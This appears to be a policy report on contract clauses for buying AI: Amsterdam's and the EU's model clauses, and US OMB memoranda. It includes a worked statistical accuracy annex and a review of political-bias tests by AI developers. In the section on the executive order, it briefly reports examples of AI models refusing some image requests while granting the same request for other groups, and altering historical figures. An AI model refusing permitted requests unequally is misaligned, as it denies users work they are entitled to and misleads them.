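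Amsterdam's standard clauses appeared in tender documents while still in draft, both in the general version and in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, which adapts them to the standard IT purchasing terms of Dutch municipalities. Gemeente 's-Hertogenbosch's *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2022) kept Amsterdam's title. The national land registry, Kadaster, put its own name into the definitions and attached the adapted clauses to a tender. Provincie Noord-Holland (2023) went further and adopted purchasing conditions for algorithms, with the same basic definitions, as official provincial terms.

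Bergen op Zoom changed Amsterdam's clauses the most. Its vendors must answer a short questionnaire that gives a first estimate of a system's risk under the EU AI Act. They must also report changes in technique, data or variables, which fills the gap in Amsterdam's article 7. If the city thinks a system could harm fundamental rights, the vendor must cooperate in a human rights or ethics assessment and then take the measures the city considers advisable. This last duty is much stronger than anything in Amsterdam's text, because it lets the city order changes to the system itself. Vendors of off-the-shelf products have more reason to refuse this clause than any other.

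The Association of Netherlands Municipalities (VNG) cites Amsterdam's conditions as an example in its *Position paper AI algoritmen en gemeenten* (2026), but uses a weaker version in its own standard IT terms. VNG Realisatie's *Inkoopvoorwaarden GIBIT 2023* (2023) explains that a vendor must process data lawfully and neutrally, deliver an accurate system, and be able to explain how the system works and why it reached a particular decision. The explanation must be good enough for a court to review the decision, but the vendor need not reveal the algorithm. The vendor may also use the municipality's data for its own purposes after fully anonymizing it. These terms probably reach more contracts than Amsterdam's, because a municipality that uses the standard IT terms gets them automatically.

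The same revision cut the vendor's maximum liability for most kinds of damage from ten times the annual fee per incident to twice the fee. On a contract worth €100,000 a year, the maximum fell from €1 million to €200,000. Amsterdam's clauses set no penalty, so what a city can recover for a breach depends on general terms like these.

At least one buyer has avoided the problem by having the vendor guarantee that the contract includes no high-risk system. This guarantee appears in *Concept voorwaarden Artificial Intelligence (AI) en Algoritmische toepassingen (At)*, a draft in another Dutch tender.

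These documents all show that buyers published the clauses or put them before bidders, but none is a signed contract. Bidders in a Dutch tender normally bid on the attached terms, so some vendors have very likely signed the clauses, but a buyer can still soften its terms in reply to bidders' questions or cancel the purchase. None of the documents records how many contracts were signed, which vendors accepted or refused the clauses, or what any vendor handed over. Of the five stages of effect, only publication is firmly documented, and signature is probable. The Dutch record so far contains no evidence on whether vendors complied, systems changed, or other customers benefited.

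The clauses could produce some evidence of their own effect. A city that has audited a vendor may publish its conclusions, including any defects it found and the deadline it set for fixing them. Publishing such a report on the parking system, then retesting how often the camera misreads license plates, would reveal more about the clauses' effect than ten more municipalities adopting the text.

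## The EU model contractual clauses for AI

Any public body in the EU can now use a longer set of clauses that builds on the ones Amsterdam wrote for Dutch municipalities. Jeroen Naves, the lawyer who had explained Amsterdam's reasons at the European Commission's webinar, drafted the longer set for a community of public buyers that the Commission supports. He combined Amsterdam's terms with duties from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was then still a proposal.

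### Three versions

Naves (2023) released the first version for public comment in April 2023 as *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence*. More than 40 experts in fields such as law, procurement and ethics took part in the peer review, according to Living-in.EU's *Supporting the responsible use of AI in European local authorities*. That September, Naves (2023) issued a revised text for public bodies to try out, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The current text is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). It is dated February 2025, but the Commission published it on March 5, after the EU had adopted the AI Act, along with a light version and a Commentary.

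Using the clauses is voluntary. Both 2023 drafts carry a notice that they are not official EU documents. The 2025 text has slightly more standing because the Commission created it as a working document, but its disclaimer says that it does not reflect an official position and that whoever uses it bears full responsibility. A city therefore can't tell a vendor that EU policy requires these terms.

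Several duties became lighter between the drafts. In April 2023 the vendor had to ensure that its data were free of errors and complete, but by September it had to do so only to the best extent possible. The vendor originally had to update its documentation after every change to the system, and now must do so only after a "substantial modification". The September draft dropped an article on monitoring the system after its release, although the 2025 text still requires the vendor to analyze data from "the post-market monitoring system". The drafts were also following the AI Act, whose final rule on data quality has the same softer wording, so the lighter duties are not necessarily the result of vendor influence. Quality management and conformity assessment, which were optional in the September high-risk version, are now mandatory.

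### What the vendor must do

Suppose Eastbrook, the invented city, were in the EU and wanted software that recommends whether to grant an applicant housing benefit. The AI Act classifies such software as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties for permitted systems. The city would attach the high-risk clauses, which have 21 articles and eight annexes, to an ordinary contract covering matters such as payment and liability.

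Before delivery, the vendor must set up a risk management system that identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from the intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a caseworker approving every recommendation without opening the file. The vendor must then reduce those risks, test the AI system against thresholds set in advance, and give the city the records. If the city asks, the vendor must run the test in the city's own environment. But the vendor also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The September draft required that judgment to be "reasonable", a word the 2025 text has dropped.

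The data article requires the vendor to examine where its data came from, what assumptions lie behind them, and whether they could lead to discrimination. The data must also suit the place where the system will be used and the people it will affect, so a vendor that trained its system on applications from one large city would have to consider whether it works for farm workers. A drafting note warns that the article assumes the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A firm that builds on another company's language model usually has no such access. The clauses don't require the firm to pass the terms on to the model's developer, yet the firm remains liable to the buyer for the result. The April draft defined the supplier as a company selling the system under its own name. Later versions removed that limit, so they also bind resellers that had no part in building the system.

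The vendor must deliver the system with technical documentation good enough for the city or an outside expert to judge whether the system complies. Annex C lists the contents, including the main design choices, any pre-trained components, signed test reports, and accuracy for particular groups of people. This is much more than Amsterdam's vendors have to hand over without being asked.

The duty to update the documents depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The 2025 definition covers changes that the vendor's initial assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. A vendor that replaces the underlying model could argue that the change does not affect compliance, so a city that wants notice of every new model should write its own clause.

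The system must also log its operation. The vendor must preserve the logs it controls for the whole contract and give them to the city at the end, so that records exist for the city to audit. Real-time access to the logs is optional.

On human oversight, the vendor must enable the city's staff to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. One paragraph provides for "either one or both of the following types of measures", but the list is missing, evidently because of a copying error. The AI Act has the same sentence and lists two types: measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the user carries out.

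Article 9 requires the vendor to keep the system in compliance with these requirements after delivery, until the contract ends. Under article 13, the vendor must correct any failure immediately, including one that the city points out. The vendor must also document a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment, in which it checks its own work against the clauses.

The duty to explain individual decisions has changed the most. Suppose the software recommends refusing an applicant because her file contains no proof of rent. Under the September 2023 text, the vendor had to help the city tell her that, and which change to her application would have led to a different result. In 2025 the whole article became optional. A city that includes it can ask for help explaining the software's role and the main elements of the decision, but the vendor no longer has to help identify the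 change that would have altered the result, which is what the applicant mostly wants to know.

### Who gets the data

The clauses divide data by origin. Data that the city supplies, or that the parties create under the contract, belong to the city, even after the vendor cleans or labels them. The vendor may use them only for the contract unless Annex B allows more. It must destroy them on request and provide evidence that it did.

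Data from the vendor or a third party stay with their owner, but the city may use them as far as the contract requires. The city may also demand a copy, unless Annex B provides otherwise. If the parties leave that annex blank, this right covers the vendor's training data. A vendor's lawyer will probably notice this, and a vendor that uses a commercial language model couldn't comply with such a demand.

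Each side indemnifies the other against claims arising from its own data. In 2025 the vendor's indemnity expanded to include intellectual property and data protection claims that result from using the system itself. The clauses assign rights to the data sets but have no rule on who owns what a model has learned from them. Living-in.EU's *Procurement Clauses of AI* reports that participants in a 2023 workshop found ownership of trained systems hard to define and thought buyers would have to settle it case by case.

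### Audits

The audit article closely follows Amsterdam's, including the rule that the city owes the vendor no fee if the audit finds a breach. It also allows an audit after a substantial modification.

All three EU versions repeat Amsterdam's drafting error of limiting the duty to repair defects after an audit to breaches of "this article". If an audit found that the benefit software was inaccurate, the city could still rely on the general duty in article 13 to correct failures, but that duty has no mechanism that puts the vendor in default when it misses a deadline. A buyer can fix the error by replacing "this article" with "the Agreement".

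### What the light version drops

The light version is for systems outside the high-risk category that could still harm people. Eastbrook's chatbot for residents would probably qualify. The light version has 15 articles, and the comparison in the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* shows it keeps the rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, oversight and accuracy. It leaves out quality management, conformity assessment, the public register and the audit.

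Losing the audit article matters most, because without it the city has to take the vendor's word on compliance with much of the rest of the contract. The omission is also at odds with the Commentary, which, according to Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*, suggests audit mechanisms and registers even for systems that pose no clear risk. Sanchez-Graells warned in 2023 that a buyer that starts from the light version and doesn't know the other one will not notice what is missing. He also saw a risk that buyers would game the choice between the two versions if the final Act let vendors judge whether their own systems were high-risk.

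The light version is stricter than the high-risk version in two places. It obliges the vendor to help the city assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions. Both obligations are optional in the high-risk version, probably because the AI Act already provides for such assessments and explanations in many high-risk cases. But the Act places those duties on the public body that uses the system, so a city that leaves out the optional articles could have to give an applicant an explanation without a specific clause requiring the vendor to help.

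### The AI Act and its delayed deadline

*Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI*, a set of workshop slides by Naves (2023), traces each part of the clauses to its source. The requirements for the system and most of the vendor's duties follow the proposed AI Act, while the data rights and the duty to explain come from Amsterdam. The aim was to let buyers impose the Act's duties by contract before they became law. The Commentary, as the Oregon State Bar quotes it, describes the clauses as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable".

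The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed them to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

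Until those dates, the vendor of Eastbrook's benefit software owes these duties only if it has signed a contract that contains them, though other law, such as data protection law, already applies. Suppose the city signed a three-year contract on January 1, 2027, and put the software into service that spring. Under article 111 of the Act, the high-risk duties apply to a system already in service when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. Unless the vendor significantly redesigned the software, the contract would therefore be the only binding source of these duties for all three years. Even for a system that the Act covers, the data rights and the yearly audit would still be useful, because they go beyond what the Act gives a buyer.

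A vendor that plans to launch new high-risk systems in the EU after December 2, 2027, will have to prepare most of these documents anyway, so it should be fairly willing to accept clauses that only require them sooner. But because of the delay, a vendor that would have had to be ready in August 2026 can now tell buyers that it has another sixteen months under the law.

The delay also helps in testing whether the clauses work. Once the Act applies, it will be hard to tell whether a vendor wrote its risk report because of the contract or because of the law. Before then, a difference between vendors that signed the clauses and similar vendors that did not would be reasonable evidence of the contract's effect.

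### The blank annexes

Sanchez-Graells's main complaint about the EU text is that it leaves out the hard part. His favorite example is article 8, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which he calls "an empty shell". The article requires the vendor to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and refers to Annex G for what that level is and how to measure it. Below its heading, Annex G contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

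The other references to accuracy don't set a level either. Annex D requires the vendor's instructions for use to state the accuracy level "referred to in article 8", which leads back to Annex G. Article 2 requires testing against thresholds defined in advance but doesn't specify who defines them. If the parties leave Annex G blank, the city has no number to enforce, and the vendor can supply its own in the instructions. The annexes on transparency and human oversight are just as empty. Annex H, on robustness and security, at least lists the kinds of attack to consider, such as tampering with the training data.

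The drafter knew of the difficulty and used his slides to ask workshop participants how to deal with vague terms from the Act. Feedback from the consultations led to several more annexes in the September version, so that buyers and vendors could agree on the details themselves. The accuracy annex had been blank since April. In *Beyond the Buzzwords*, a later blog post for an institute that trains European officials, O'Connell was still asking how to turn the clauses into measurable requirements.

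The 2025 Commentary explains which version suits which system and how the clauses could fit into a larger contract. It advises private organizations against adopting the whole set, though they may borrow parts. Sanchez-Graells found its guidance on article 8 "equally limited". He expects the industry to end up filling the gap, a shift of power he calls regulatory tunnelling. He thinks the few buyers skilled enough to write the annexes themselves would hardly need the model clauses.

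Sanchez-Graells is right about the text, but no drafter could have written one error rate into model clauses for every public body in Europe. An error rate that is acceptable for a parking camera may be too high for a benefits office. The Commission could still have supplied the method: what counts as an error, how many cases to check, and how many errors amount to a breach. Sanchez-Graells calls for a library of worked-out options for each annex, and an entry for accuracy needn't be long.

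### An accuracy annex with numbers

Suppose Eastbrook writes into Annex G only that "the error rate shall not exceed 5 percent". A year later, an auditor checks 400 randomly chosen cases and finds 28 errors, or 7 percent. The city declares a breach. The vendor replies that the auditor happened to draw a bad sample.

The vendor has a point. If p is the error rate in the sample and n the number of cases, the usual approximate 95 percent interval for the true rate is

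p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 28 errors in 400 cases, this gives 7 percent plus or minus 2.5 points, or about 4.5 to 9.5 percent. Since that range includes the 5 percent limit, the audit doesn't prove a breach by this standard. If the auditor had found 112 errors in 1,600 cases, the rate would still be 7 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 5.75 to 8.25 percent. The limit would then fall outside the interval, and the vendor could no longer plausibly attribute the excess errors to sampling.

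The city's lawyer could object that the interval is the wrong test, because the city only wants to know whether the rate is too high. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, the chance of finding 28 or more errors in 400 cases would be about 4.8 percent. By a one-sided test at the common 5 percent level, the smaller audit therefore does establish a breach, just barely. A civil court might also accept weaker proof than either test demands. The same 28 errors can thus support opposite verdicts, and the verdict also decides whether the city owes the vendor a fee for the audit. The annex has to name the test or, better, replace it with a simple count:

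> An error is a recommendation that differs from the correct decision. Two caseworkers shall separately determine the correct decision from the same file, and a third shall decide if they disagree. A missing recommendation counts as an error. The error rate shall not exceed 5 percent. Once a year, the City shall draw at random 1,600 cases that the system handled in the previous twelve months. If the sample contains 100 or more errors, the Supplier is in breach of article 8. The Supplier shall then correct the system within 60 days. The City shall repeat the test, at the Supplier's expense, on 1,600 new cases that the corrected system has handled.

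The count of 100 is 6.25 percent of the sample, which gives the vendor some margin for chance. A system with a true error rate of 5 percent would fail about 1.5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 7 percent would fail about 90 percent of the time. In an audit of 400 cases, the 7 percent system would pass almost half the time, even under the one-sided test that favors the city.

Large samples are expensive to review. If two caseworkers each spend 15 minutes on every file, 1,600 cases will take 800 hours of staff time. The city could check 400 cases first, which would take 200 hours, and stop if it finds 20 errors or fewer. If the system's true error rate were 7 percent, the city would wrongly stop early only about one time in fifteen.

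Under the annex above, the city has to prove that the system is bad, but before delivery it can reasonably ask the vendor to prove that the system is good. For example, the city could accept the system only if it makes no more than 60 errors on a test of 1,600 old files. A system with a true error rate of 5 percent would pass about one time in a hundred, and one with a rate of 3 percent would nearly always pass.

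An average error rate can also hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose 160 of the 1,600 applicants filled in the form in a second language, and the software gets 24 of their cases wrong, or 15 percent. If it makes 56 errors in the other 1,440 cases, the total is 80, and the vendor has still met its 5 percent limit. A city that cares about this group needs a separate limit for it and a larger sample of its cases.

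Eastbrook could adapt such an annex without being one of the few highly skilled buyers Sanchez-Graells has in mind, and other cities could reuse it. The city can't choose between a 5 percent limit and a 2 percent limit from the statistics alone. It also needs to know how often its caseworkers are wrong and what vendors can deliver, and it has to decide how many wrongful refusals it will tolerate.

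### Evidence of use

The Commission's procurement staff planned to find out how the clauses worked in practice. At the November 2023 workshop, a Commission policy adviser announced that the Commission's research center would build a tool for public authorities to report their experience. In *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI*, the Public Buyers Community also promised a note on where to report uses of the clauses.

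Public Buyers Community's *Procurement of AI*, the community's main page, still invited public bodies in 2026 to try the clauses and send feedback, but listed no pilot that had done so. The latest additions to the platform's library in late November 2026 also included no account of a purchase under the AI clauses.

Some buyers may well have used the EU clauses without telling anyone, since a city can copy the text without permission and has no duty to report it. Evidence of this would be in tender files on national portals or in the EU's tender database. Dutch tender documents provide such evidence for Amsterdam's clauses. So far, no tender or signed contract using the EU clauses has been documented, and no vendor is known to have delivered a risk report, log or explanation because of them.

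Claims that private companies are adopting the clauses have equally little evidence behind them. The Oregon State Bar's article calls the clauses "battle-tested" and says they are fast becoming a standard for private contracts. It cites law firms' remarks that companies may find the clauses useful, but names no company that has signed them. The EU clauses have been shown to reach only the first of the five stages of effect. A completed Annex G, with the audit that followed it, would be the first direct evidence that they had reached a later stage.

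## US federal memoranda on what agencies must ask of AI vendors

Since 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, has issued three memoranda on buying AI. Agencies must follow them, but the memoranda mostly list what a contract has to cover and leave the wording to each agency. The EU, by contrast, has written complete clauses that buyers don't have to use.

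### From a memorandum to a contract

OMB memoranda are instructions to other parts of the executive branch and do not bind vendors. According to a footnote in OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, the memorandum governs only agencies' own purchasing and creates no obligations for contractors.

Federal instructions reach AI vendors in several steps. In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress directed OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with federal guidance on using AI. OMB writes the memorandum, each agency rewrites its purchasing procedures to match, and a contracting officer puts the resulting terms into a solicitation and then into the contract. A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures.

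*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent out three templates for applying OMB's latest memorandum. The office that wants the AI uses the first to select the information it needs from the vendor. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third is contract language for the statement of work. Only the third can bind a vendor, and the military services may tailor it, so two Pentagon contracts can impose different duties under the same memorandum.

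OMB told agencies to update their policies by March 11, 2026, but the Department of Energy (2026) issued its letter on the subject in May, and the Pentagon's templates came more than seven months after the deadline. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, wrote its own AI clause, with a start date of October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

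### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

M-24-18 had little time to take effect. OMB dated it September 24, 2024, and released it on October 3, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). Contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety had to comply by December 1. For all other AI, the rules covered only solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum, or from March 23, 2025. The new administration rescinded it on April 3, so for most AI the rules covered only eleven days of solicitations.

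The replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, also had a 180-day wait and began applying to new solicitations on September 30, 2025. There are very few contracts in which to study how the 2024 rules affected vendors.

In the White House (2025) announcement of the new policy, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes. The new policy dropped many of its predecessor's requirements, but it kept the main rule on data and in some respects widened the rules on testing.

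M-24-18 listed a permanent ban on training commercial models with agency data among its "best practices." Under M-25-22, contracts must include terms on the use of government data, and agencies' procedures should ensure that those terms permanently prohibit such training without the agency's explicit consent. The newer ban is closer to a requirement, but it covers only non-public data. M-25-22 omits an earlier requirement that contracts address disclosure of copyrighted material in the training data.

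**Testing.** The 2024 memorandum's strictest testing rules applied only to AI that could affect rights or safety. M-25-22 extends the core of those rules to AI contracts generally. Agencies must use test data of their own choosing for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not have access to those data. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to run the tests. Agencies must also try out proposed systems before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable." That would have helped the city employees who told Johnson and colleagues that they had to sign a contract before they could test a system. But M-25-22 drops the request for test results on discrimination against particular groups. It also protects only an agency's right to disclose test results internally, whereas the 2024 text barred contracts from restricting disclosure at all.

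M-25-22 has much weaker documentation rules than the earlier M-24-18. For AI affecting rights or safety, M-24-18 required agencies to consider eight categories of information, including the source of the training data and the system's performance for demographic groups. For general-purpose generative AI, contracts had to require records of how the vendor had trained and tested the model, including the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). M-25-22 only encourages agencies to seek documentation "where appropriate," though for high-impact uses agencies must tell vendors what they will require. It also drops M-24-18's requirement that agencies have vendors report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours.

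Both memoranda include requirements meant to keep agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor. Contracts must address the transfer of knowledge to agency staff, the ability to move data and models elsewhere, rights to code produced under the contract, and price transparency. The 2024 memorandum also opposed fees for taking data out of a cloud service.

M-25-22 merges two older categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, into "high-impact" AI. The term covers a system whose output is the primary basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, housing, credit or access to government services. Contracts for these systems must ensure compliance with the minimum safeguards in a companion memorandum, M-25-21. If software recommends refusing a benefit and a caseworker approves the refusal, the agency could argue that the system is not high-impact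 because the caseworker's judgment was the primary basis for the decision, even if she approves nearly every recommendation.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), took a position on chatbots' politics, which neither memorandum had done. It allows agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles.

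The first principle, **truth-seeking**, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, **ideological neutrality**, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

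That exception is broader than the order's title suggests, because a vendor can keep some ideological judgments in its product if it discloses them. The order told OMB to let vendors do so through documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, was due by November 20 and came out on December 11. It repeats both principles almost word for word but omits "such as DEI." The memo covers every large language model that an agency buys, whatever the use, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to apply it. Models under a free, open-source license are also exempt, though agencies should check them before use.

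Agencies had to include the terms in new solicitations and orders from the day the memorandum was issued. They should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend. By March 11, 2026, they also needed a way for their staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. It was still in force in October 2026, when Tenaglia reminded the military's buyers that compliance was mandatory.

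### Papers, not a test

At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model (the Pentagon and Anthropic later fell out over restrictions of this kind)
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox will do.

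Large developers commonly publish the first three already. A vendor can hand over this whole package without changing a line of its model.

An agency that wants more information, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the system prompt, content filters, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask whether any development took place abroad and whether the vendor altered the model to comply with foreign regulations. A reseller may have to disclose any filters or instructions it added to the model. OMB admits that resellers often know less than the developer and depend on the developer's willingness to help. It also advises agencies not to demand model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

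The two principles are behavior requirements, but M-26-04 sets no test questions, scoring method or pass mark for either. An agency that believes a model is slanted therefore has to prove it without an agreed test. The EU's blank accuracy annex has the same weakness. The order had told OMB not to be too prescriptive, so the omission was at least partly deliberate. An agency could still write its own test into a contract, using its power under M-25-22 to evaluate a system with its own data.

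Under the order, contracts must require the vendor to pay for decommissioning the system if the vendor fails to correct a breach within a reasonable period and the agency terminates the contract. M-26-04 adds that agencies should label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment," to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to take corrective action. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly makes a material false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The requirements OMB wants labeled are the requests for documents and information, so a vendor that lied about its bias tests would face much greater legal risk than one that honestly reported mediocre results.

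### The dispute over the principles

The order includes examples to justify its requirements. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for other races. Supporters can fairly say that these were errors of fact or unequal treatment, and that a government shouldn't pay for either. Few users of an off-the-shelf chatbot can see which instructions its developer gave it, so a slant could enter thousands of federal documents unnoticed. The order also leaves the private market alone, stating that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" there. At the signing, President Trump said more bluntly that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the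 AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Critics object that the order is not itself neutral. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) observes that the order's definition of bias leans toward supporting the government's own position on contested issues. It also cites studies in which models that focus on factual accuracy appear politically biased when the facts favor one side. For example, if a federal analyst asks whether a job program raised employment, and most of the good studies agree that it did, truth-seeking requires the model to report that. An official who opposes the program may still regard the answer as partisan.

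A supporter can reasonably reply that the second principle forbids only judgments that developers *intentionally* encode, and that following the evidence isn't that. But this distinction is hard to enforce, because agency staff report outputs, which rarely reveal what the developer intended. OMB made its text more even-handed by deleting "such as DEI", but the order with the original wording remains in force.

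Hickok (2026), who had earlier called for mandatory human rights rules in federal purchasing, criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. When GSA put the "unbiased AI principles" into a draft clause, they were among the points that drew objections from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

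### Did vendors change their models?

Within four months of the order, two leading developers published tests of political bias. It is tempting to conclude that the order worked.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test of about 500 questions. It covered 100 topics and asked about each in five ways, from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. On immigration, for instance, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version begins by declaring that the country is being invaded. Another AI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults:

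- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, and lower was better. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. The models were least objective when answering strongly charged liberal questions. In a sample of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of answers showed signs of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, though, so that figure is a poor measure of how it answers those who do. The test also left out answers that rely on web search, and an OpenAI model did the grading.

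Anthropic followed on November 13 with an open-source test built on pairs of prompts, one leaning left and one leaning right. It compares how well the model engages with each and also measures how often it refuses. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, gives these results:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
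| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Axios reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 percent for political even-handedness, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.1. Anthropic designed the test, but two competitors' models scored higher, which is weak evidence that the test does not favor Anthropic's own models. The test used single exchanges about US politics, so it could not detect a slant that develops over a long conversation. M-26-04 sets no minimum score, so a score of 66 percent would not disqualify a model.

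Neither company gave the order as its reason. OpenAI wrote that it did the work because users need to trust ChatGPT, and its post does not mention federal purchasing. Anthropic said in Axios that it wants its products to treat opposing viewpoints fairly. A company might prefer not to say publicly that it was responding to the White House.

The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that the order was not the main cause. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, fifteen days after the order, so it must have done most of the training earlier. Objectivity was already a goal in OpenAI's 2024 specification for model behavior. In January 2025 the company removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, saying it was streamlining the text, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). Anthropic has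 trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Fortune corrected Roytburg's article on this point because the first version got the timeline and the motive wrong.

The order may still have influenced what the companies published, and when. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and a good score gave the company a useful answer to him. But Axios reports that technology companies were already adjusting their policies to Republican complaints before the order. General political pressure is therefore a more plausible cause than the purchasing rule, which did not yet require anything of vendors. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how a company could comply.

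AI vendors may also have influenced the federal requirements. M-26-04 gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation, four weeks after Anthropic published a test of that kind. This may be a coincidence, since paired prompts were not a new idea. Such influence would fit Sanchez-Graells's prediction that buyers without a standard will take one from the industry.

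Scores since the memorandum don't settle the matter. Anthropic now runs its test before each launch and reports 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, barely different from the 2025 results. The test could hardly show a large improvement because scores are already so close to the maximum. Anthropic's assessment of the later Opus 4.8 found it substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, but this could also have several causes.

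A dated record of a complaint, a repair and a retest, like Eastbrook's, would be better evidence of a contract's effect. Without such a record, someone could run the same test on old and new models from many developers and check whether models from developers with federal customers improved more than the rest.

### AI for a dollar

While OMB was still writing its guidance, GSA negotiated agreements that gave agencies the leading chatbots almost free. It did this through OneGov, a program in which it bargains for the government as a whole. In August 2025, GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal executive agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic then offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google followed at 47 cents per agency and xAI at 42 cents.

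OpenAI stated that it would not train its models on what federal employees typed or on the answers they received, which is essentially the data rule in M-25-22. But OpenAI already gave its business customers the same assurance, so the government got a useful term without changing the company's practice.

The August agreements also came before the rules that might have made them stricter took effect. M-25-22 did not yet cover new solicitations, and the order required neutrality terms only in contracts signed after OMB's guidance. An agency that ordered a chatbot in September 2025 could therefore leave out neutrality terms that were required in orders placed the following January.

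A nominal price weakens the ordinary remedies. If a vendor charges an agency one dollar, the agency can withhold only that dollar. It could in principle recover far more by billing the vendor for the extra cost of a replacement, which might cost millions, but there is no extra cost if a rival also charges a dollar. The order's rule on decommissioning costs would be more useful here than in most contracts, since those costs do not depend on the price.

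A vendor that charges an agency $1 may still accept costly contract terms because it hopes to sell the product at full price later. A hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees would normally pay $300 per employee for a chatbot, or $3 million a year, and the vendor would spend $1 million a year running it. At a price of $1, the vendor loses about $1 million in the first year, so canceling would save it money that year. But if it sees an even chance of three more years at $2 million profit each, its expected later profit is $3 million. Before signing, it would therefore still accept an audit clause that cost it $150,000 rather than lose the customer.

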